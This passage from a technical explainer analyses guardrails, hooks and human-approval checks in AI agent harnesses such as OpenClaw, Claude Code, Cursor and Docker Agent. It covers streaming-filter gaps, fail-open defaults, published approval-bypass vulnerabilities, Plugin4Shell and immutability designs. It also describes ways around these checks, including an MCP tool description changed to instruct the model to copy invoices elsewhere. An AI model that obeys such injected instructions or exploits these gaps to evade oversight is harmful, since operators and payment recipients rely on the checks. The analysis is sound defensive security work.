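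Kong documents both approaches. In full buffering, the gateway keeps the complete response in memory and inspects it before sending any of it to the user. In frame-by-frame inspection, it holds each piece of a stream until there is enough text to inspect, then forwards that piece.

With either approach, the plugin can't inspect generated images or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text), and it checks only the text in messages that mix text with other media. Full buffering lets the detector read all of an answer's text in context.

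Frame-by-frame inspection can miss a violation that is spread over several frames. If the phrase "cancel payment" is banned, but one frame ends with "cancel" and the next begins with "payment", a filter that reads each frame separately won't find it. Even when the filter catches a violation, the user has already received the earlier frames.

Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* lets an operator choose how many tokens (short pieces of text) to collect in a buffer before each inspection. A 1,000-token answer needs 20 inspections with a 50-token buffer and five with a 200-token buffer. Kong notes that smaller buffers allow quicker rejection but can mean more calls to the detector.

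NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes a way to catch phrases that are split between chunks. The system keeps the last tokens of each chunk and adds them to the start of the next chunk before checking it. The check can then find the whole phrase, but the user already has the first part.

LiteLLM lets a custom guardrail hold back a chosen number of characters at the end of the text. For a banned phrase of n characters, holding back n − 1 is enough, because an unfinished match can't be longer than that. "Cancel payment" has 14 characters, so the guardrail would hold back 13. No fixed number works for a check on meaning, since a sentence near the end can change the sense of one at the beginning.

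Other products differ in what they send before the check finishes. Apache APISIX, another gateway, has a Lakera plugin with a block mode that releases a stream only after scanning all of it (*ai-lakera-guard*). AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which is the default, and an asynchronous one. Portkey's gateway checks the answer after the stream ends and leaves any action to the application (*Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions*).

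| Product and setting | Text the user can receive before its check finishes | What happens when the check finds a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache APISIX, block mode | None | A refusal replaces the answer |
| LiteLLM, built-in guardrails by default | None | The user receives none of the answer |
| AWS, synchronous | None | The user doesn't receive the offending chunk |
| AWS, asynchronous | Chunks sent during the scan | AWS blocks later chunks |
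| NVIDIA, default | The chunk under inspection | The stream ends with an error |
| LiteLLM, custom guardrails after the call | The whole answer | LiteLLM records the result |
| Portkey | The whole answer | The application receives the result |

The two LiteLLM rows can use the same mode, post_call. An operator who replaces a built-in guardrail with a custom one could therefore keep the same mode but log a violation instead of blocking it. AWS doesn't support masking in asynchronous mode, which makes sense because the user may already have the text to be masked.

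OpenAI's separate Guardrails library waits for the output checks unless the developer turns streaming on. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that with streaming, violating content may appear briefly before a guardrail trips, and recommends streaming only for low-risk applications.

### When the check itself breaks

A detector can time out, crash or return something unreadable, and the pipeline then has to fail open or fail closed.

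Apache APISIX's Lakera plugin has two similarly named settings for requests it can't check. The fail_open setting applies when Lakera returns an error or times out, and by default APISIX blocks the request. The fail_mode setting applies when the plugin doesn't recognise traffic as an AI request, and by default APISIX lets it through unchecked.

The first setting applies to a streamed answer that APISIX can't reassemble, so APISIX blocks it by default. Neither setting applies to an answer that contains only a tool call, because it has no text to scan and nothing has failed. APISIX releases that answer, and according to APISIX, "tool-call arguments themselves are not sent to Lakera". An agent's instruction to pay Acme is often this kind of answer, and it would pass the output check with the amount and account unexamined.

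LiteLLM's defaults for Gray Swan's detector are nearly the opposite of APISIX's, which stop text during an outage but never examine the payment call. After the model responds, LiteLLM sends the detector the answer's tool calls, including the payment call, even when the answer contains nothing else. But if the detector breaks or returns an unusable score, the request proceeds unless fail_open is set to false.

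The names of these modes can mislead. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, the default "Fail-Safe" mode continues when a guardrail breaks, and "Fail-Secure" raises an error. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean almost the reverse, a system that refuses access unless there is a reason to grant it.

In Claude Code, whether a failed handler blocks a tool call can depend on how it fails and where it runs. A shell-command handler blocks the call if it exits with code 2, but normally not if it exits with code 1, the usual Unix error code. A timeout normally lets the call continue, but blocks it if a developer registered the handler as a callback through Anthropic's Agent SDK. On Windows, some failed handlers block the call by default, but the same failure lets it through once the user installs Git Bash. Anthropic recommends setting the behaviour explicitly in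 that case.

A detector that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which a pipeline either runs without the check or stops. A homework chatbot might reasonably keep running. A payment agent should probably stop, since a company can pay a late invoice the next day but may never recover a wrong payment. The case for stopping is stronger when the request itself can break the check, as Shaw's large integers did, because failing open then lets through the requests that the check couldn't handle.

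### Changes to the output after its check

A check on the complete answer can still miss a problem if an output hook changes the answer afterwards. Suppose a privacy plugin replaces account numbers with markers before the request reaches the model, then restores the numbers in the reply. An output check that runs before the numbers are restored finds only markers and accepts the text. If the reply is an email to a supplier, the supplier receives a customer's account number.

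The next recipient may be a tool instead of a person. A lookup tool returns Acme's account number, and a check confirms it is on the approved list. A formatting plugin then treats it as an ordinary number and removes its leading zeros. The model copies the shortened number into the payment call, so the payment tool receives a number that was never checked.

Claude Code has a related problem with notes about tool results. A PostToolUse handler can attach a short note for the classifier that reviews the agent's later actions. If a different handler rewrites the result, Claude Code still delivers the note, so the classifier may rely on a description of a result that the main model never received. The exception is when the handler that wrote the note also returned a rewrite that Claude Code didn't use, in which case the note isn't delivered.

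Blocking a tool's output can also lead the model to repeat an action that already succeeded. LiteLLM can check an MCP tool's result before passing it to the model, and by default it replaces a blocked result with an error. If the check blocks a payment confirmation because it contains an account number, the model may treat the payment as failed and send it again. Masking only the account number avoids this because the model still receives the rest of the confirmation.

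## Published vulnerabilities in plugin ecosystems

Most of the failures described so far were found in documentation and experiments. Public vulnerability records describe flaws in released software, and most name the version that fixed the flaw.

Most of the flaws below have CVE or GHSA numbers. CVE numbers cover software of every kind. GHSA numbers come from GitHub, the code-hosting site where many open-source projects publish security advisories. A record usually has a CWE category and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and 7.0 to 8.9 is high. Versions 3 and 4 of CVSS are both in use.

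| Case | What the check covered | What the software used | Failure | Severity | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-53845 | Tool calls that arrived by other routes | Skill commands on a route that could skip the hook | Coverage | 2.3 low (v4), 4.3 medium (v3) | 2026.5.6 |
| OpenClaw, GHSA-74wf-h43j-vvmj | Conflicting hints about which tool it was | A dangerous tool, possibly without a prompt | Binding, then coverage | 7.5 high (v3) | 2026.3.22 |
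| OpenClaw, GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq | The command text on the approval screen | Possibly a different program | Binding | 5.7 medium (v4), 4.8 medium (v3) | 2026.2.25 |
| OpenClaw, GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2 | An approval with a weak link to its command | Possibly a different command | Binding | Medium | 2026.2.26 |
| OpenClaw, GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp | What the approval screen showed | Possibly a different command | Binding | High | 2026.3.11 |
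| OpenClaw, GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47 | A command and some of its settings | The command and all of its settings | Binding | 6.9 medium (v4) | 2026.4.2 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | A tool server's configuration when the user accepted it | A later version of that configuration | Check-then-use, long gap | 7.2 high | 1.3 |
| MCP tool descriptions | The description that the user approved | The description that the server sends later | Check-then-use, long gap | No score | No single product |
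| Plugin4Shell, four coding agents | The plugin version that a reviewer approved | Whatever version the agent received | Check-then-use, long gap | High, according to its finders | Claude Code 2.1.179, Codex 0.146.0 |

### A route that skipped the hook

OpenClaw has a hook that runs before tool calls, which is where a payment validator would go. In versions before 2026.5.6, a skill command (a command that starts one of the agent's packaged skills) could reach a tool without triggering this hook. If an employee paid invoices with such a command, the validator with the 100-dollar limit would not run, whether it was ordered before or after the currency plugin.

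This gap was inside the harness, and an installer who read the list of hooks and put the validator at the correct one would still have had it. In the earlier example of a script that contacts the bank directly, an installer could have predicted that a tool hook wouldn't cover the script, because the agent had left the tool channel.

The company VulnCheck scored the flaw at 2.3, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The score is based on the assumptions that an attacker needs some privileges and favourable conditions, and that the harm to the system's integrity is low. That seems fair for someone who uses the hook to keep a log, but if a company's only spending limit is a handler at that hook, the flaw removes the limit.

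According to OpenClaw's advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces in *OpenClaw*, the practical impact depends on the operator's configuration. The advisory tells operators to "avoid relying on hook-only enforcement for skill commands until patched". A second limit inside the payment service would have kept working even before the patch.

A related advisory from July 2026 concerns changes to skills in OpenClaw. An operator could require approval for each change, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026), a tool call from the agent could apply the change while the policy was still "pending". This resembles a check that runs alongside the model and finishes too late, except that the operator had explicitly configured the harness to wait.

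### Approvals that covered something else

The largest group of vulnerabilities concerns human approval. OpenClaw can show an operator a shell command and wait for approval before running it, which is useful only if the computer runs the command the operator approved. Several records from 2026 describe ways the executed command could differ from the approved one.

OpenClaw version 2026.2.25 fixed a flaw in which OpenClaw identified an approved command by its displayed text. The program that ran could differ from the one shown, according to *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities.

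The next day's version, 2026.2.26, tightened the link between approvals and commands, as OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* describes. A request for approval on a connected machine must now include the command as a list of separate arguments, and the harness must have a binding record in a specific format before it uses the approval. Earlier versions could fall back on an older way of matching, but now a missing or mismatched record stops the command.

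In March, OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) recorded another mismatch between the approval screen and the command, this time with high severity. Its categories include CWE-436, which covers cases where two components interpret the same input differently.

A flaw published in April involved environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. OpenClaw's approval covered these settings as well as the command. But according to OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026), the approval code and the code that ran the command used different rules to standardize the settings' names. The approval could therefore omit some settings with names that work on Windows, and those settings could still take effect. An operator might approve a correct command to pay Acme without seeing a setting that tells the program which bank server to contact.

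This is a less obvious version of the earlier problem with Windows paths, because both pieces of code converted the names, but to different forms. The fix in 2026.4.2 made the approval use the rule that applies when the command runs.

Going by the version numbers, OpenClaw introduced its stricter binding, which explicitly handled mismatched settings, at the end of February and had to fix how it treated settings about five weeks later. A binding protects only the parts of a call that it includes, and it's hard to list every part that can affect what the call does.

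Binding an approval to the complete command may not help if the person approving it sees only part of the command. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes very long commands that OpenClaw cut short on the approval screen but ran in full after approval. For example, an operator could read "pay Acme 80 dollars" and approve it without seeing a second payment at the end of the command.

GitLab's *GHSA-74wf-h43j-vvmj* (2026) concerns how OpenClaw decides whether a tool is dangerous enough to require prompting the operator. OpenClaw trusted hints about the tool's identity from the request's input and metadata, even when they conflicted. As a result, it could judge a different tool from the one that ran and fail to prompt the operator.

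None of these flaws depends on timing, but one other OpenClaw entry might. *openclaw@2026.2.15 vulnerabilities*, a list for one version by the security company Snyk, includes a high-severity flaw in which an attacker obtains approval for a benign script and then runs unauthorized code. Snyk classifies the flaw as incorrect authorization, but it is also a semantic race if the attacker changes the script's contents after the approval.

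### Approvals that outlast what they approved

Approval for a command usually covers one run, but approval for an extension can last for months, during which the extension's code or settings may change many times.

Cursor asks users to accept an MCP server before it runs. The server's configuration, which includes the command that starts it, is often in a repository shared by a team. In Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier, someone could change an accepted configuration without triggering a warning or a new approval request, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136*, which contains Cursor's own advisory (GHSA-24mc-g4xr-4395). Version 1.3 fixed this.

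The attacker needed write access to the shared repository or some other way to write files on the user's machine. The vulnerability closely matches Bishop and Dilger's two conditions for file races. It meets the programming condition because Cursor relied on an old approval without comparing the current configuration with the one the user had accepted. It meets the environmental condition because someone else can edit the configuration, which is true of almost any shared project.

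Check Point Research, which found the flaw and reported it to Cursor on July 16, 2025, points out that the editor runs the configured command again at every project launch. A developer who opens the project every working day would run the command about 250 times a year after approving it once. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.2, much higher than the score for the skipped OpenClaw hook. The higher score makes sense because a changed configuration can run any command the attacker chooses.

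MCP has a similar weakness that doesn't require a shared file. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to call it. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned that a server can send a harmless description when the user approves a tool and a different one later. If the new description contains an instruction to copy every invoice to another address, the model may follow it, even though the user approved only the original description.

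A harness can store a fingerprint of the approved description and ask for approval again when the text changes. This protects what the model reads, but the program behind the description runs on someone else's server. Its owner can change what the payment tool does without changing the description.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugins have the same problem, and pinning is the usual answer. A plugin marketplace is essentially a catalogue that lists where the agent can download each plugin. The catalogue can pin a plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of its code. The version-control program Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from the snapshot, so changed code has a different hash. A reviewer reads the code once, the catalogue records the hash, and every later installation should get the code that the reviewer read.

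On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a vulnerability in how four widely used coding agents install plugins. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to hold.

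Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent looks up which commit is actually in its folder and stops unless this matches the pin. If H(c) is the hash of the code in the folder and p is the pin, the agent should install the plugin only when

H(c) = p.

It matters that the agent makes this comparison at the end, because a check on the download alone would have passed. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit, but different code could end up on the disk.

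AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages in late September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What the vendor's pages show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.179 and confirmed this to AIR on June 17 | The release has nine notes, and none mentions the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on August 12 | The changelog has an entry on verifying plugin commits |
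| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry on verifying the commit |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on August 4 that it won't fix a product it is retiring | Google moved consumer users to a different tool in June |

The evidence for the fix is stronger for Codex than for Claude Code. OpenAI's changelog independently confirms that Codex needed such a check and now has it. The version number for Claude Code comes only from AIR and from what Anthropic told AIR.

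Anthropic may have had a good reason to stay quiet in June, since a public note would have pointed attackers to a flaw that the other three agents still had. That reason mostly disappeared when AIR published the details, but Digital Matters still found no CVE number or vendor advisory. An administrator who installs updates only when the release notes mention security would have had no cue to install 2.1.179.

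GitHub stated in its documentation that changes to a repository's branches would not affect a pinned installation of a Copilot plugin, but AIR reported that this guarantee was broken. On October 28, GitHub (2026) listed stronger plugin and marketplace controls among its new features for Copilot in VS Code. Such controls may limit which plugins are installed, but they fix this flaw only if Copilot also compares the installed code with the pin.

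AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything when it happens. The attacker still needs control of the repository behind a plugin the victim uses. This is possible if a developer turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account or the repository gets a new owner.

AIR's own figures suggest that repository takeovers are a realistic threat. In earlier research, it counted 925 skills in use that had been hijacked through their repositories or could be, affecting 134,000 agents. That finding is hard to reconcile with AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that customers who use them weren't affected. These points cast little doubt on the central finding, which OpenAI's fix supports, but they are a reason to be careful with the headline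 claim of millions of affected agents. That figure is an estimate of how many agents had the flaw, not how many received malicious code.

### What pinning and verification repair

Reviewing a plugin before installation is a check, and each later run of the plugin is a use. The gap between them can be months, compared with fractions of a second in races between tool calls.

Suppose a plugin's developer publishes a new version once a month on average, at random times. The earlier formula for accidental changes then gives these chances that at least one new version appears after the review:

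| Time since the review | Chance of a new version |
| --- | --- |
| One minute | 0.002% |
| One day | 3% |
| One month | 63% |
| Six months | 99.8% |

If the plugin's version isn't pinned, a company that installs it on a new laptop six months after the review will almost certainly get code that its reviewer never read, even without an attack. Most of the changes since the review will be harmless, but the review isn't evidence of that.

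According to Kapner's guide for Red Hat (2026), Claude Code plugin updates come with neither a pinned version nor a content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. Marketplace catalogues can pin plugins, so this probably applies only to unpinned entries.

The guide gives a similar warning about GitHub Actions, which are automated jobs that build and test software. A project can refer to somebody else's action by branch name. Each run then executes the branch's current code, often with access to passwords and deployment keys. People sometimes call this pinning to a branch, but the branch's owner can point the name at different code, just as a path name can be made to point to a different file. A commit hash avoids this problem because it identifies the contents themselves.

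With a verified pin, the agent will either install the code that the reviewer read or stop, whatever the developer publishes after the review. An unverified pin may be worse than no pin in one respect, because it gives people a reason not to check the code again.

Several problems remain even when the agent verifies the pin. The reviewer may have missed something in the original code. The plugin may download further code or instructions at runtime that its hash doesn't cover. Another program on the machine, such as a Claude Code command handler, may edit the plugin's files after installation. The agent would catch such edits if it compared the hash each time it loaded the plugin, but not if it did so only during installation.

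Pinning also delays security fixes, because a pinned plugin doesn't receive them until someone reviews the new version and updates the pin. A company with 20 plugins, each updated once a month, would have 240 reviews a year. If it falls behind, its machines keep running old versions with known flaws. If it approves updates without reading them, pinning ensures only that every machine has the same unreviewed code.

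In the payment example, a verified pin would ensure that each employee's machine runs the version of the currency plugin that the finance department tested. It wouldn't change the order in which the plugin and the validator run, so the 95-euro invoice would still go through on every machine.

### Why the records are hard to count

In July 2026, one index listed 1,408 vulnerability records under CWE-367, the category for check-then-use races. That count covers all software, including operating systems and browsers, so it is very weak evidence of how common these failures are in AI harnesses.

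A search of that category would also miss the OpenClaw flaws whose categories are available:

| Flaw in OpenClaw | Category in the record |
| --- | --- |
| Skill commands skip the hook | CWE-693, failure of a protection mechanism |
| Settings drop out of the approval | CWE-178, improper handling of upper and lower case |
| Hints about a tool suppress the prompt | CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs, and CWE-863, incorrect authorization |
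| The approval screen and the command differ | CWE-436, conflicting interpretations, and CWE-863, incorrect authorization |

These classifications are defensible, since none of the four flaws is a race. But the categories are based on the coding mistake and don't record whether a check covered the action, which is what someone relying on the check wants to know. CWE-863 appears twice, but it covers any error in deciding who may do what, so a researcher looking for approvals that applied to the wrong call would have to read the descriptions one by one.

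Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. The skipped-hook vulnerability has one CVE number and two GHSA numbers. OpenClaw published one of the GHSA entries. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, lists the other as *GHSA-r7vv-6763-m739* (2026), which has the same description as the CVE record and links to OpenClaw's advisory.

Duplicate advisories are common for OpenClaw. Corgea lists 100 OpenClaw advisories, though such a round number may be a limit of the list. In one run of eight consecutive entries, four are labeled "Duplicate Advisory", and the eight cover only six different flaws.

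Severity scores are also hard to combine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the skipped hook 2.3 under version 4 of CVSS and 4.3 under version 3. A survey that kept only flaws of medium severity or higher would therefore include it under version 3 and exclude it under version 4. The flaw in which a different program could run scores higher under version 4 (5.7) than under version 3 (4.8), so the newer version isn't consistently more lenient. A ranking that mixes the two versions partly reflects which one each scorer used.

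The greatest difficulty is that a record exists only if somebody finds a flaw and somebody publishes it. Roughly,

number of records = number of flaws × share found × share published.

Suppose one harness has 40 flaws. Researchers find half of them and the developers publish all of those, so it has 20 records. Another harness has 100 flaws, but researchers find a fifth of them and the developers publish a quarter of those, so it has five records. Judged by the number of records, the second harness looks four times as safe, although it has two and a half times as many flaws.

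The figures are invented, but both effects appear in the real cases. OpenClaw credits the same person, tdjackey, with reporting the flaws it fixed in 2026.2.25 and 2026.2.26, so one dedicated researcher can noticeably change a product's total. OpenClaw's code is also public, so anyone can look for flaws in it. Plugin4Shell affected four of the most popular coding agents but had no CVE number in early October, so a count of CVE records would not include it. OpenClaw's list is long partly because it publishes detailed advisories, and a comparison based on such counts would penalize it for doing so.

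The records are more reliable for narrower purposes, such as establishing that a failure has occurred in released software and identifying which version an operator should install. They can also show how a type of flaw develops, as with OpenClaw's successive repairs to its approvals.

### Installed plugins as trusted code

None of the nine cases in the table is an ordering fault, but the definition of a vulnerability tends to exclude such faults, so the table does not show that they are rare.

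OpenClaw treats installed plugins, logged-in operators and features meant to run code on the machine as trusted. It counts a trusted party's action as a vulnerability only if the action crosses a separate boundary, such as a policy, an approval, an allowlist, a sandbox or a login. The advisory on the skipped hook repeats this position and limits its scope to the affected feature. The flaw was a concern because less trusted input might reach the route without the hook.

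This position is partly reasonable, because a plugin that runs inside the harness's process can already read the user's files and alter requests. If each such ability counted as a vulnerability, the records would fill up with descriptions of how plugins work, and the only fix would be to remove plugins. Operating systems give ordinary programs similar access, and when an installed program deletes the user's own documents, people call the program malicious and don't usually blame the operating system.

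The approval flaws show that the boundaries still matter. OpenClaw doesn't support mutually hostile people sharing one installation, so it could have dismissed many reports about approvals. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25123*, which reproduces the advisory on displayed commands, OpenClaw accepted that report because the flaw "breaks the operator approval boundary itself". The operator, who is also a trusted party, was deciding based on false information.

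Whether a change to a payment counts as a vulnerability can therefore depend on which check it defeats. If an installed plugin raises an amount after the operator has approved it, there is a good case for an advisory, because the approval is one of OpenClaw's own boundaries. If the plugin raises the amount after another plugin's validator has accepted it, OpenClaw might regard the validator as a policy boundary, or the change as one trusted extension editing a request, which is what the hook is for. The position as written doesn't settle this, and the supplier receives the wrong amount whichever check the plugin defeats.

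OpenClaw's position makes users responsible for a plugin's misbehaviour but doesn't make misbehaviour less likely. Users may not realise how much responsibility this gives them. Someone who installs a currency plugin probably thinks they are trusting it only to convert currencies, but they are also trusting it not to interfere with any safety check on the machine.

A further obstacle is that an advisory normally names one package, a range of affected versions and a version that fixes the flaw. The 95-euro payment involves a validator that compares numbers correctly, a plugin that converts currencies correctly and a harness that runs both as documented. The lost policy checks on DeepSeek Harness came from two plugins by different developers and the order in which they registered. In cases like these, it isn't clear which package an advisory would name, or whose next version would count as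 the fix.

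## Immutability: fixing the request once it is checked

A harness can protect an accepted payment request by making it immutable, so that no plugin can change it after the check. If the validator V accepts x, the tool receives x and never a modified version m(x), so the result of the check still applies.

Immutability preserves the validator's decision even if that decision was based on the wrong value. If the validator accepted 95 when it should have been given 104.50, freezing the request at that point only guarantees that the tool receives 95.

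### Views, copies and freezes

Suppose the harness stores the payment as a record with a smaller record inside it:

```
payment
    supplier: "Acme"
    amount
        value: 95
        currency: "EUR"
```

A read-only view lets an extension read the harness's own record but not write to it. The view restricts only the extension that holds it, so other code with ordinary access can still change the amount in the record, and the view then shows the new amount.

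An extension with a private copy can change anything in it, and the harness's record stays the same unless the harness accepts the changes. The copy has to include the inner record, or the extension and the harness will still share the amount stored there.

A deep freeze makes the record and everything inside it unchangeable for all code that uses it. An ordinary freeze often covers less. In JavaScript, the language that OpenClaw's plugins and Claude Code's mods run on, the standard freezing function fixes only the outer record, according to MDN's *Object.freeze()* reference page. After that, a plugin can't change the supplier or swap in a different amount record, but it can still change the value inside the existing amount record to 104.50. A developer who tested the freeze by trying to change the supplier would wrongly conclude that the whole payment was safe.

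MDN gives a short function for deep freezing that starts with the inner records. The function can run forever if records refer to each other in a circle, and it can freeze something that other code needs to change. JavaScript also can't freeze raw binary data, so an invoice attached as bytes would need a private copy. A frozen record can also contain a property that a function recalculates at each read, so the validator and the tool may still get different values. A payment record containing only text and numbers avoids these problems.

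Trying to change a frozen record throws an error in some JavaScript code and fails silently in other code. A silent failure is worse here because the currency plugin would continue as if it had converted the amount, and the tool would pay 95 dollars for a 95-euro invoice, 9.50 dollars too little.

### How OpenClaw freezes a call

According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, a handler that runs before a tool call can return new parameters, block the call or ask for a person's approval. Each handler receives its own copy of the original call. If several handlers return new parameters, OpenClaw uses the last set. A request for approval freezes the parameters selected so far, so later handlers can't change what the user is approving, though they can still block the call.

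Priority determines which handlers run later. In OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, handlers with higher priority numbers run first, the default is 0, and handlers with equal numbers run in order of registration. Only the first approval request counts, so a later plugin can't substitute its own question. Later handlers can still block the request, which is sensible because a block can't cause a payment the user didn't approve.

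The private copies have a less obvious effect. Suppose an approval plugin asks the user whether to pay Acme, and quotes the amount in the call it received. OpenClaw's documented rules then lead to these results:

| Arrangement | Amount in the question | Amount frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currency plugin first, then approval plugin | 95 | 104.50 |
| Approval plugin first, then currency plugin | 95 | 95 |
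| One handler converts the amount and asks | 104.50 | 104.50 |

In the first arrangement, the approval plugin runs after the conversion but still reads the original amount. The plugin writes the approval question, so unless the approval screen also shows the selected parameters, the user agrees to 95 and the tool pays 104.50. This happens even though the freeze works as documented, because it protects the converted amount.

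In the second arrangement, OpenClaw discards the conversion, and the tool underpays the supplier. Only the combined handler gets both columns right. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* allows this design. A handler can return new parameters with its request for approval, and OpenClaw applies them only if the user approves.

A validator that enforces the 100-dollar limit has the same problem. It receives 95 whatever its priority, so running it after the currency plugin doesn't help, although it would in a system that passes each change to the next handler. Its acceptance doesn't prevent further changes to the request either, because OpenClaw treats a decision not to block as no decision. The limit therefore belongs in the same handler as the conversion, or in a check after all rewriting.

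OpenClaw also has "trusted tool policies", which run before the ordinary handlers, and recommends them for jobs such as enforcing a budget. Running first lets a policy stop a call before any ordinary plugin acts on it. But it also means a budget policy reads the amount before an ordinary currency plugin has converted it.

### What the freeze has to cover

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets a handler change both the tool name and the input in a call before the tool runs. If a harness like this froze only the input, approved arguments could go to a different tool.

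Environment variables are another gap, because OpenClaw plugins can add them to a shell command through a separate hook that runs after the tool-call handlers. OpenClaw discards variables that could redirect the command, such as PATH, which sets where the system looks for programs, and records the rest with the approval. The April advisory on omitted settings shows why that record matters.

### No rewriting at all for Codex tools

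OpenClaw can use OpenAI's Codex as its underlying agent, in which case Codex runs its native tools itself. OpenClaw's plugins can observe or block calls to those tools, but OpenClaw rejects any attempt to rewrite the calls' parameters.

OpenClaw's *Codex hook boundaries* explains that Codex owns the record of a native call. OpenClaw can mirror some events but can't edit Codex's version unless Codex provides a way. If OpenClaw accepted a rewrite anyway, its plugins would be working from a call that Codex never ran.

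This rule is stricter than the approval freeze because it applies from the start, whether or not anyone asks for approval. No OpenClaw plugin can invalidate another plugin's check by changing the parameters, so priority no longer matters for that purpose. The drawback is that a currency plugin can't correct the parameters of a native tool call. It can only block the call and explain the correction, leaving the model to make a new call.

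In one mode, when a plugin asks for approval of a native call, OpenClaw records the requirement and waits for Codex to send its own approval request for the same call. OpenClaw then asks the user and passes the answer back to Codex. When OpenClaw runs a tool on Codex's behalf, however, its plugins act on the call within OpenClaw.

### Frozen inputs in other frameworks

Several frameworks freeze what handlers read, which isn't the same as freezing what a validator has accepted. In JAZ, the harness described in *Harness as a Language* (2026), a hook can't change the agent's state directly. Instead, it returns a description of the change, and JAZ applies changes only after all hooks for that event have finished. Every hook therefore reads the same values, regardless of the order they run in.

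AwakenWorks' *Plugin System Internals* describes a similar design for its agent software. All hooks in one phase run in parallel on a frozen snapshot and return proposed changes, which the engine merges and applies together. If two hooks try to write to a value the developer has marked as exclusive, the engine detects the conflict, splits the changes into compatible batches and runs the rest in sequence. This deals with the lost updates that Claude Code's parallel handlers can produce, at least for values marked as exclusive.

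Neither design alone solves the 95-euro invoice problem. As with Claude Code's parallel handlers, a validator that shares an event or a phase with the currency plugin misses the conversion, so the validator has to run later, on the merged result.

Pi, an open-source coding agent, takes the opposite approach. According to Pi's *Extensions*, handlers change a tool call's input in place, in the order the extensions loaded and registered, and later handlers receive the changed input. A validator that runs last in Pi would read 104.50 and reject the payment. But this arrangement does not lock the input after a check or a confirmation, so any later handler can still change what an earlier one accepted.

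### Rewriting first, then freezing

The main objection to immutability is that pipelines need to rewrite requests. Plugins have to remove account numbers for privacy, translate Spanish requests into English, and convert amounts in euros. A harness that blocked all changes would be safe from late rewrites but much less useful.

The usual reply is that these plugins need to change the request, but rarely after the check. A harness can run all of them in one phase and freeze the result before the validators start. Docker's *Hooks* documents this arrangement for Docker Agent, a program for running AI agents. Transforms run one after another, each on the output of the previous one. Guards, which can't rewrite anything, then check the final arguments in parallel, and the strictest answer applies. Permission rules and human approval follow.

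With the 95-euro invoice, the guard therefore reads 104.50, and Docker Agent refuses the call. Guards run even if the user has switched on automatic approval. The type of hook determines what a handler may do, so a currency plugin can't make the final change to the request by registering as a guard.

Older Docker hooks can still change a call after the guards have run, so Docker reruns the guards and permission rules on the changed call. Suppose an invoice for 90 euros is converted to 99 dollars and passes the guard, and an older hook then adds a 5-dollar fee. The guard runs again on the 104-dollar total and rejects it. If a guard asks for approval in this second round, the user must answer again, even if they chose "always allow" earlier.

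However, Docker doesn't run the transforms again. If the older hook inserts an account number, the privacy transform won't remove it, because it has already finished. A guard could refuse any call that still contains an account number, but someone has to write it. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest when every rewriter has moved to the early phase, where Docker advises putting new ones.

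A guard that fails always blocks the call, but a transform that crashes in the rewriting phase only produces a warning by default, and the call continues without its change. If the currency plugin fails this way, the guard reads the unconverted 95 and accepts the call. An operator can set the transform to block on errors instead, which seems clearly right for a conversion that a spending limit depends on.

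Partial changes can also damage a nested record. Docker lets a transform return only the top-level fields it changes, but a returned inner record completely replaces the old one. A currency plugin that returned an amount containing only the value would delete the currency label, and a guard that compared numbers might not detect the loss.

Some changes can't easily move to the early phase. If a privacy plugin has replaced an account number with a marker, the tool still needs the real number when it runs. The harness could treat restoring the number as part of the tool and allow only a fixed replacement of that marker with that number, which a validator could check in advance. Allowing general edits at that stage would make the request mutable again after it was checked.

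### Honest plugins, separate processes and hostile code

Immutability works well against an honest plugin. A currency plugin can't convert an amount after the check has accepted it, and if the harness reports the refused change, the plugin's author or the installer can move the conversion ahead of the check.

Immutability also works against a plugin in a separate process, provided that the harness sends the plugin only a copy of the request and stops accepting changes once it has a decision. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's shell-command handlers get only a copy. Docker's plugins also get only a copy. A malicious script can alter its copy without changing the harness's record, but it may still be able to edit files that the payment relies on.

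The boundary has to separate untrusted handlers from the permission rules as well as from the harness. EvoTrias, the program-improvement plugin by Ai and colleagues mentioned earlier, starts a separate short-lived process for each hook event, runs all the handlers for that event inside it, and passes each one's return value to the next. This keeps the handlers out of the harness's memory but not out of each other's, so a hostile handler added to that process would share memory with the permission rules.

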